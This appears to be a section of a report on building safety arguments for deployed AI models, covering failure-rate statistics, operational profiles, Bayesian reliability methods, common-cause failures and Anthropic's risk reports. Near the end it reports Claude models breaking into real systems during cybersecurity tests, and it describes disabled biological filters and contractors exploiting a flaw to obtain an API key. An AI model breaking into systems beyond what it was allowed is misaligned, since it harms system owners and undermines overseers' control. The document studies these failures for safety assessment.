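Supporters of a single argument can argue that training sometimes changes behaviour in situations very different from those used in training. A general argument about a model's aims is therefore possible, but the developer has to support it with tests that involve tools, unfamiliar names and cues drawn from the worst of the model's training data. The developer also has to estimate how many of these the model recognised as tests. The argument would cover the model as released, but not after a customer trained it further.

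Supporters of separate arguments can claim that good behaviour in chat is weak evidence about how an agent will behave, but testing the agent in the control room wouldn't be enough by itself. A rare phrase in a log might trigger misbehaviour yet never appear in a month of trials. The utility doesn't know what was in the training data, so a separate argument for the waterworks would still need the developer's help.

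The evidence suggests that the developer of a shared core should also list the assumptions that the deployer hasn't trained the model further and that the assistant's name and standing instructions resemble ones the developer tested. The utility could check the first easily, and the second if the developer published what it had tested. The developer should also say whether its safety training included tools and form-filling or only conversation. These steps wouldn't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, so the utility still has a reason not to let the assistant change the chlorine dose without an operator.

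## Can evidence from one deployment support a claim about another?

A model could respond to each kind of request the same way in chat and in a control room, and still fail much more often in one of them because people there ask for different things. Engineers call an argument from past use "proven in use". According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), they need one when a product with a service history moves to an environment it wasn't developed for.

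Suppose a failure is a session in which the model states a seriously wrong figure as fact. With invented counts, the developer's logs might look like this:

| Deployment | Sessions | Failures | Failures per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat assistant | 9,900,000 | 10 | About 1 |
| Company agent | 99,000 | 20 | About 202 |
| Control-room assistant, on trial | 1,000 | 0 | Unknown |
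| All three together | 10,000,000 | 30 | 3 |

The bottom row gives the pooled rate, one failure rate for all deployments together. It is the average of the separate rates, weighted by each deployment's share of the sessions:

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.0099 × 202 + 0.0001 × 0 ≈ 3 per million

The pooled rate is reasonable for predicting the total number of failures as long as the traffic stays the same, but it is a poor guide to any one deployment. The agent's failure rate is about 67 times the pooled rate, and the control room hardly affects it. If the assistant had failed in one control-room session in 100, the pooled rate would have risen only from 3 to 4 per million.

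The pooled rate can also improve without any deployment becoming safer. If chat traffic doubled and each deployment's failure rate stayed the same, the pooled rate would fall to 2 per million, but the company's agent would still send out as many wrong figures as before.

### How much a clean record proves

The control room had no failures in 1,000 sessions, but its failure rate may not be zero. Let q be the true rate and N the number of sessions, and assume that the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

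1. (1 − q)^N = 0.05
2. N × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean sessions give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 per million, which is a thousand times the pooled rate. The control room's actual rate is probably much lower, but 1,000 sessions are too few to show that.

The same rule gives the amount of testing a claim needs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the utility needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure. At 1,000 sessions a year, that takes 30 years, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 sessions.

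At the 200 questions a day used in the earlier examples, the utility would reach 30,000 questions in five months of full use. But those questions wouldn't be independent. If a silent sensor makes the assistant fail on every question about it that day, 150 days of questions may provide little more evidence than 150 independent tests, and the upper bound would then be 2%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the result.

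This is easier for nuclear engineers. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, in England. It was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in at most one emergency in 1,000. Such a system normally starts afresh after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and testers can easily tell whether it responded correctly.

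The utility could also run 30,000 simulated tests in days by replaying old control-room logs. It would then have to show that the mix of tests matched the mix of requests in real use.

### Operational profiles

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, set out a systematic way to describe that mix in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993). He defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In its simplest form, it is a list of operations and their probabilities. For a telephone service called Fone Follower, Musa (1999) lists answered voice calls with no pager (18%), unanswered ones (17%), fax calls (15%) and other operations, with the probabilities adding up to 100%.

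An operational profile specifies how often each condition listed in an operational design domain occurs. Two companies could run the same agent within the same domain and still have very different failure rates if one uses it mostly for meeting minutes and the other mostly for invoices.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. GPT-4o answered about 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If a tenth of a user's questions resemble the harder test and the rest resemble the easier one, it gets about 13% wrong. If nine-tenths resemble the harder test, it gets about 41% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the same change raises its error rate only from 11% to 15%. These mixes are assumed, not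 measured from real use. The method also assumes that each task is a fresh session, which the paper warns does not hold for agents with memory or tools.

A deployer with a short log doesn't know its own usage profile precisely either. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a study of systems that combine several models, therefore doesn't rely on a single prior belief about usage when the log is small, and it includes the uncertainty about the profile in the final estimate.

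### A bound on the new failure rate

If the developer knows both profiles, it can put a limit on the failure rate in the new setting. Sort requests into types. Let p be a type's share of the old traffic, p′ its share of the new traffic and f the chance that the model fails on it. Assume that f is the same in both settings. Then:

1. The old failure rate r is the sum of p × f over all types.
2. The new failure rate r′ is the sum of p′ × f over all types.
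3. Let S be the largest value of p′/p for any type. Then p′ is at most S × p for every type.
4. So r′ is at most the sum of S × p × f, which is S × r.

Suppose requests with a missing figure make up 0.1% of chat traffic and 20% of the company agent's traffic. Their share is 200 times as large for the agent, and the share of all other requests is slightly smaller, so S is 200. The chat assistant fails about 1.01 times per million sessions, so the bound for the agent is 202 failures per million.

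That is exactly the rate in the agent's log, because every failure in this example involved a missing figure. The chat assistant failed on 10 of 9,900 such requests, and the agent failed on 20 of 19,800. The model is equally reliable in both deployments on any given type of request, so the 200-fold difference comes entirely from what people ask it to do.

If only five of the ten chat failures had involved missing figures, the same calculation would predict about 101 failures per million for the agent. So a developer that records each failure's type can often make a better estimate than S × r. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting existing test results in this way when the tests don't follow the expected profile.

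The chat rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from only ten failures. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per million, which would raise the agent's bound to about 340.

The bound for the control room looks almost too good. It is about 10 failures per million if a reading is missing in 1% of the control room's sessions, ten times the share in chat, and no other type of session is more than ten times as common there as in chat. The utility's own trial could establish a bound no better than 3,000 per million, so by using the developer's chat logs the utility would seem to have avoided centuries of testing.

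### When the bound fails

Applying the chat record to the plant this way assumes that a silent chlorine sensor is the same type of input as a missing date in a history essay. If they are separate types and chat users have never pasted in live plant readings, the sensor type's share of chat traffic is zero, so p′/p has no finite value and the chat record gives no limit.

The utility then has to assume the worst or run tests. If unfamiliar plant logs appear in 5% of its sessions and the assistant might fail on all of them, they could add 50,000 failures per million sessions. If the utility runs 1,000 independent tests on such logs and sees no failures, the rule of three limits that addition to at most 0.05 × 3/1,000, or 150 per million. This approach is still useful because the utility can concentrate its tests on what is new.

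How many requests count as new depends on how finely the developer sorts them. If the types are broad, almost all of them have appeared in chat before, but it is hard to believe that the chance of failure within each type stays the same. Even the layout of a prompt can matter. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which format changes that kept the meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old and small model, by up to 76 percentage points. Narrower types make the assumption more believable but leave fewer old sessions in each type, and some types will have none.

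Tools cause a different problem, because they can change the chance of failure on a familiar type of request. Let K be the largest factor by which that chance rises for any type. The bound becomes S × K × r, and we can't find K by counting requests. If K were 25, roughly the largest jump between fields of work in the earlier experiments, the company agent's bound would rise from 202 to about 5,000 per million. K has no limit for failures that are impossible without the tools, such as emailing a customer's records to the wrong address.

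Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, counted how often each piece of a program's code ran instead of sorting the program's inputs. In one small example, a branch that had run in 1% of tests ran half the time in use, and the bound on the failure rate rose 17-fold. Bishop acknowledged that the scaling was open to challenge, because a piece of code can run as often as before but receive more of the values that make it fail. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model, since much the same code runs whether the question is about chlorine or history.

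### Testing for customers you haven't met

Developers usually test a model before they know who the customers are. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to allow for this when the tests produce no failures. Let n be the number of tests of a given type and p′ that type's share of real use. At 95% confidence, the failure rate in real use is at most about three times the largest value of p′/n across all types.

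In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of input. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, are of the rarest type. In real use, that type turns out to make up 10.2%:

| Tests, all passed | Share of the rarest type in use | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original 3,000 | 0.2%, as in the tests | 0.1% |
| The original 3,000 | 10.2% | 4% |
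| 300 more of the rarest type | 10.2% | 0.22% |
| 300 more of every type | 10.2% | 0.1% |

Six tests can't support a strong claim about a tenth of the system's work, however many tests of other types the system has passed. Adding 300 well-chosen tests makes up most of the shortfall. Ehrenberger's older formula gives about 0.2% for the second row, roughly a twentieth of the correct figure, so intuition is unreliable for this calculation.

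The method assumes that tests are independent, that failures are reliably spotted, and that the chance of failure on each type of request doesn't change. It also requires the model to pass every test, which is hard for a language model. Suppose the developer wants to promise a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to any customer for whom missing figures make up at most 20% of requests. The model must pass 0.2 × 30,000, or 6,000, tests on missing figures without a failure, and enough on the other types too. The promise would be false for the model in our example, which fails on about one such request in 990. The method would correctly rule the promise out, because the model would almost certainly fail at least one of the 6,000 tests.

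### Conservative Bayesian inference

The utility may have reasons to trust the assistant other than session counts, such as an inspection of the software around it. Bayesian methods represent this trust as a prior and combine it with test results. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify that much detail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The method then finds the worst result across every prior consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

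For example, suppose the utility's engineers are 80% sure before testing that the assistant fails in at most 1 session in 10,000. They want to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean record would do least to rule it out. After 1,000 clean sessions, their confidence in the claim is at least:

0.8 × 0.9999^1000 / (0.8 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.2 × 0.999^1000) ≈ 0.91

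By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 clean sessions to support the same claim at 95% confidence. But the engineers were already 80% confident before the trial, so most of their 91% comes from that earlier belief, and a regulator would be right to ask why they held it.

Prior beliefs can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe, but still leave too much to be practical. By the standard calculation, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that this falls to 69 million miles for someone who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver.

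### Borrowing a record from another setting

Under the usual statistical methods, any change in a system or its use invalidates the old record. Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers give that record partial weight if they have some confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. In their invented figures, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The car then completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding evidence from 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the worst-case confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios from 84% to 90%. That is about as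 much as 120 more summer scenarios would raise it, and each further thousand winter scenarios adds less.

Here, a lot of evidence from one deployment gives only a little support to a claim about the other. The comparison between chat and the control room would start from a much weaker position, because it's hard to see what would make an engineer 90% sure that advising on chlorine is no harder than answering the public's questions.

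Even if the utility were 90% sure that the control room is no worse, that wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose the chat assistant never fails. There is still a 10% chance that the control room is worse, and nothing limits the failure rate in that case, so the worst-case expected rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or one session in ten. This follows from a result in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020). They studied replacing an old system with a new one, but they believe the same mathematics applies to moving one system to a new environment. They also warn that assuming the move makes no difference can lead to very optimistic estimates, and give Ariane 5 as a case where engineers wrongly believed that the new environment was no worse.

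More failure-free operation in the old setting can even reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which worst-case confidence rises until the old record reaches about 500 million uses without a failure, and then falls. This can happen because a new setting may be no worse than a mediocre old one but still worse than an excellent one. As the old record grows, the old setting is less likely to be mediocre, and the belief that the new one is "no worse" may have depended on the old one being mediocre.

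The effect disappears if the engineers can defend the stronger belief that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one, however good the old one turns out to be. But without tests in the new setting, even an endless clean record in the old one can't guarantee more confidence than they have in that belief. If they are 90% sure that the new setting is no worse, a billion more clean chats in the old one can't guarantee 95% confidence.

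The stronger belief is reasonable when engineers add an independent safety check to an existing system, since the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. The company could rely on it after adding an approval step to its agent's emails, as long as employees kept giving the agent the same kinds of task and the new step didn't make them careless. The utility can't rely on it to treat chat logs as evidence of how safely a system would handle chlorine.

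### Which evidence to keep

A developer making a single argument can use the pooled rate to estimate total failures across all its customers. To promise each customer a failure rate, it has to use the worst deployment's rate. In the example, it doesn't know which deployment that is, because the agent has the highest measured rate, at 202 per million, but the control room's could be 3,000 per million.

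Separate safety arguments can still share evidence. If fifty similar waterworks each log 1,000 sessions a year without a failure, all using the same version of the model, together they reach 30,000 in a little over seven months. Pooling is reasonable here because the settings are alike, though someone has to check that they are. A fault that hits all fifty on the same day would count as far fewer than fifty independent failures.

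The transfer bound works particularly well for a safety argument with a shared core and local parts. The developer can publish the number of tests and failures for each type of request, along with the tools the model had during testing. The utility can then multiply each failure rate by how often it receives that type of request, and test whatever the developer's list doesn't cover. It couldn't do this if the developer published only an overall score.

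Such a result is valid only for a limited time. Zhao would tie each claim to a stated group of users, a version of the service and a period of validity, and notes that the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing, among other things, can change while the model's name stays the same. The utility's use may also change, for example if operators start asking about pumps as well as chlorine. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that monitors the operational profile while the system is running and updates the estimated risk when the profile changes, so that engineers can decide how many extra tests to run.

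The utility can also make a smaller claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest estimating the chance of having no accidents over a limited period, such as the next year, and expanding use only as the accident-free record grows. The control room could start with one shift a day and require operators to check every figure against the instruments. A month of this limited use wouldn't prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but it might justify a second month.

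## What each arrangement overlooks

All these methods start from a developer's list of deployments, which can be incomplete. Anthropic meant its February risk report to cover all its models and activities, and included an appendix listing every Claude model by release date. The report still left out about 50,000 people who could use the models without one of the main safeguards.

### The human feedback platforms

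Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models on human feedback platforms and judge the answers, then uses those judgments in training. Its more capable models normally run with blocking classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report, those filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, and most contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

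The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the people and programs that look for misuse afterwards. Safety arguments often multiply the miss rates of successive safeguards. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 100 and a later review misses one in ten of those, only one in 1,000 gets past both. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, but here a single flag disabled both.

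Outside vendors vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker in its reports (individuals or small groups with limited resources). Such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer (someone who tries to make the model misbehave).

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed on the platforms in that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

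- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

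This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts, because Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as the way in for an attacker. With a clean random sample of 30, up to about one in ten of the others could still be concerning, by the rule of three.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", but it now says the risk at that time was low. It also infers an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

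Anthropic has already found other gaps. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the biological filters. Anthropic also did not notice at first that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it found three of these incidents by reviewing old transcripts. According to thezvi, it reviewed them only after OpenAI disclosed its own similar incidents.

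### Would separate arguments have found the gap?

A team writing a safety case for the feedback platforms would have had to state who the users were, who had vetted them and which filters were running. Checking the filters would probably have exposed the flag. But someone would first have had to decide that the platforms needed a safety case. A company could easily overlook the platforms when listing its deployments, because the contractors who used them were helping to build the models.

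Separate arguments make omissions easier to notice if the developer blocks access to the model in any setting that lacks one. People who want to use the model in a forgotten setting will then find they have no access and complain. With a single argument, the omission can go unnoticed, because a claim about "all deployments" reads the same even if its writers missed one. The rule has to cover internal traffic too, or a flag like Anthropic's will bypass it.

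Outside reviewers can't easily find a missing setting either. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's own report, which is enough to find a weak step in the argument but not a platform the company forgot to mention. They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, calls the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

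### A thousand deployments of one model

Separate safety cases can all be correct and still leave out a serious risk. Suppose 1,000 deployments of one model each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent:

1. One deployment gets through the year without a failure with probability 0.9999.
2. All 1,000 do so with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905.
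3. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 9.5%.

Now suppose the only possible cause of failure is a fault in the model that would affect every deployment at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 1,000 deployments fail in a given year, and otherwise none fail.

The table also includes a mixed case, in which a tenth of each deployment's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest from its own surroundings:

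| | Independent | One-tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular deployment fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In all three scenarios, every deployer can truthfully write "1 in 10,000" in its safety case. A developer that adds up the expected failures will also get the same total each time.

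The difference matters because failures that happen together can do more harm than the same number spread out. When one town's water is unsafe, its neighbours can send tankers, unless their own water is unsafe too. Say a lone failure does one unit of harm, but each failure does five when all 1,000 happen at once. The expected harm is then about 0.1 units a year if the failures are independent and 0.5 units (0.0001 × 5,000) if they are fully shared.

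A shared fault can also make a local argument wrong. Suppose the utility's safety case relies on a neighbouring waterworks to supply the town in an emergency. If the two plants fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million. If both use the same model and the fault is fully shared, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The utility would need to know which model its neighbour uses, but a safety case about its own control room gives it little reason to find out.

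### Different models with the same weaknesses

The neighbour could use another developer's model, but this would probably help less than the overall error rates suggest. Two models can fail together without sharing any weights if they find the same questions hard. Suppose each invents a figure in one answer in 1,000, and only when a sensor is silent, which is the case for one question in 100. Each model then invents a figure in one in ten of those answers. Even if the two models' errors are otherwise independent:

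- The overall rates suggest that both will be wrong in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000 answers.
- Both will actually be wrong in 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 answers.

A utility that used one model to check the other would therefore miss errors 100 times as often as it expected.

The earlier experiments suggest that models from different developers share some weaknesses. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested failed when writing up data for a journal, and all six that Cartagena and Teixeira tested did worse in infrastructure than in human resources.

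Both experiments compared kinds of task, so they don't show how often two models give the same wrong answer to the same question. That rate matters in the control room, because the operator would have a reason to check the sensor if the models invented different chlorine levels, but not if both invented the usual one. An ordinary alarm on the sensor would be a better check than a second model, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first model.

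### Dependence on a few suppliers

When more organisations rely on the same few suppliers, a shared fault can affect more of them. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI for core work, including managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. In 2024, they examined the risks of concentrating so much information and so many systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they say several large outages have since demonstrated those risks. They now see AI investment concentrating in a handful of companies too.

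The outages are good evidence that trouble at one supplier can interrupt service for many customers at once, but weaker evidence about wrong answers, which are harder to notice. Operators can see that an assistant is offline, but they may not realise that it is giving 1,000 control rooms the same made-up chlorine level.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI relies on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. If a burst main cut off a data centre's water, the utility could lose its AI assistant just when its operators were busiest.

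According to the study, AI will probably displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene. This could undermine the safety case for the waterworks even if the model stays the same. The earlier calculation was based on operators catching nine in ten errors. If many utilities cut their night shifts because the assistants seemed reliable, that share could fall at all of them in the same year, but each utility would see only its own decline.

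Pendleton and colleagues advise adding protections before AI becomes too costly to remove. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports the advice, but it doesn't show how often AI systems will fail.

### What a model update changes

A developer can change 1,000 deployments in a day by updating its model. The work that follows depends on how the safety argument is arranged:

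| Arrangement | What people must argue again | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Single argument | Every claim about what the model can do and tends to do, and about whether the safeguards still work on it | The developer, once for all deployments |
| Separate arguments | Every claim that relied on the old model's behaviour, in all 1,000 safety cases | Each deployer, using whatever the developer discloses |
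| Shared core with local parts | The developer's guarantees, then any local claim that relied on a guarantee or assumption that has changed | The developer, then the affected deployers |

A single argument saves the most work if it still holds after the update, but if it fails, all 1,000 deployments lose their safety argument at once. With a shared core, a weaker guarantee may not affect some deployments, such as one at a company whose employees check every figure.

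Anthropic builds on its earlier analysis instead of starting again with each model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes sections on how the new model affects the analysis in the company's latest risk report. This works well if the new model closely resembles the old one, but the resemblance needs its own evidence. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August report is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

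An old argument can also be too weak to build on. Anthropic's February argument about automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. So it didn't cover Mythos Preview, which thezvi describes as several release cycles ahead. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion even for the models it covered.

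Evidence also gets older while a report is being written. Anthropic (2025) published its pilot risk report in October, based largely on evidence up to 20 August, and the August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Deployers that receive a newer model before the next report need an interim argument, such as the comparison in a system card.

A claim may need new support when the policy behind it changes, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic wrote its February report under version 3.0 of its policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The August report explains changes to two of the policy's thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A conclusion that a model is below an old threshold doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

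For deployers, an update also restarts the count of failure-free sessions. The fifty waterworks in the earlier example log 50,000 sessions a year between them, so if the developer replaces the model every three months, they get 12,500 on each version. Even with no failures, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 4,200. A utility using only its own 250 sessions could conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 83.

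The developer can reduce the risk of a common-cause failure by giving a new version to ten of the 1,000 deployments for a month before the rest. If a new fault causes an average of one failure a year at each deployment, the trial has about a 57% chance of revealing it. A rarer fault would probably go undetected. The delay also leaves the other 990 deployments with the old model's faults for another month.

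### What a shared core must add

A contract connects the developer's guarantees to one deployer's assumptions. It doesn't show whether the developer has forgotten another deployment or how many deployments would fail together.

The developer therefore needs to list every way anyone can reach the model, including those used by contractors, testers and its own staff. Asking each team for a list may miss the same settings again. A better method is to count all requests to the servers running the model, then subtract the traffic from each listed deployment. Any remainder comes from a setting that nobody has listed. The feedback platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, which would be hard to miss in such a count, as long as the flag that switched off logging didn't also switch off the counting. This method can't find copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

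Two teams could also search separately for unlisted routes. If one finds 10 and the other finds 8, and six are the same, they have found 12 in total. The standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, so roughly one route is still missing. The true total is probably higher, because a route that is hard for one team to spot is likely to be hard for the other too.

For each route on the list, the developer has to check that the safeguards are running. Software can send a harmless test request that the filter should block, then look for it in the log. A daily test could have found the fault on the feedback platforms within a day. The test shows only that the filter is on, so the developer still has to measure how many dangerous requests it misses.

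Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its after-the-fact review of transcripts to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The controls will probably help more than the commitments, because they don't depend on people remembering them. The transcript review still leaves out some internal uses, and the inventory would have to show which.

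Finally, somebody has to make a claim about all the deployments together. The expected harm has two parts:

- **Local failures:** for each deployment, the chance of a failure with a local cause times the harm it would do.
- **Shared causes:** for each shared cause, its chance times the harm when all the affected deployments fail together.

In the mixed case above, local failures contribute 1,000 × 9/100,000 × 1, or 0.09 units of harm a year. The shared fault contributes 1/100,000 × 5,000, or 0.05 units. The shared fault accounts for a tenth of each deployment's risk but more than a third of the total harm.

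The developer knows how many customers use the same version, while the deployers know how much harm a failure would do locally. They have to combine this information, and a regulator may have to do so where different developers' models share a weakness. The total also needs some allowance for settings that nobody has found. Nobody can calculate that allowance reliably, but after the feedback platforms Anthropic would find it hard to justify setting it at zero.

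An expected total can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster, so the claim also needs a limit on the chance that many deployments fail together. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in a million chance each year that more than 100 fail at once. In the mixed case, the shared fault makes the chance ten times that limit, even if all 1,000 deployers have shown that their own risk is tolerable.
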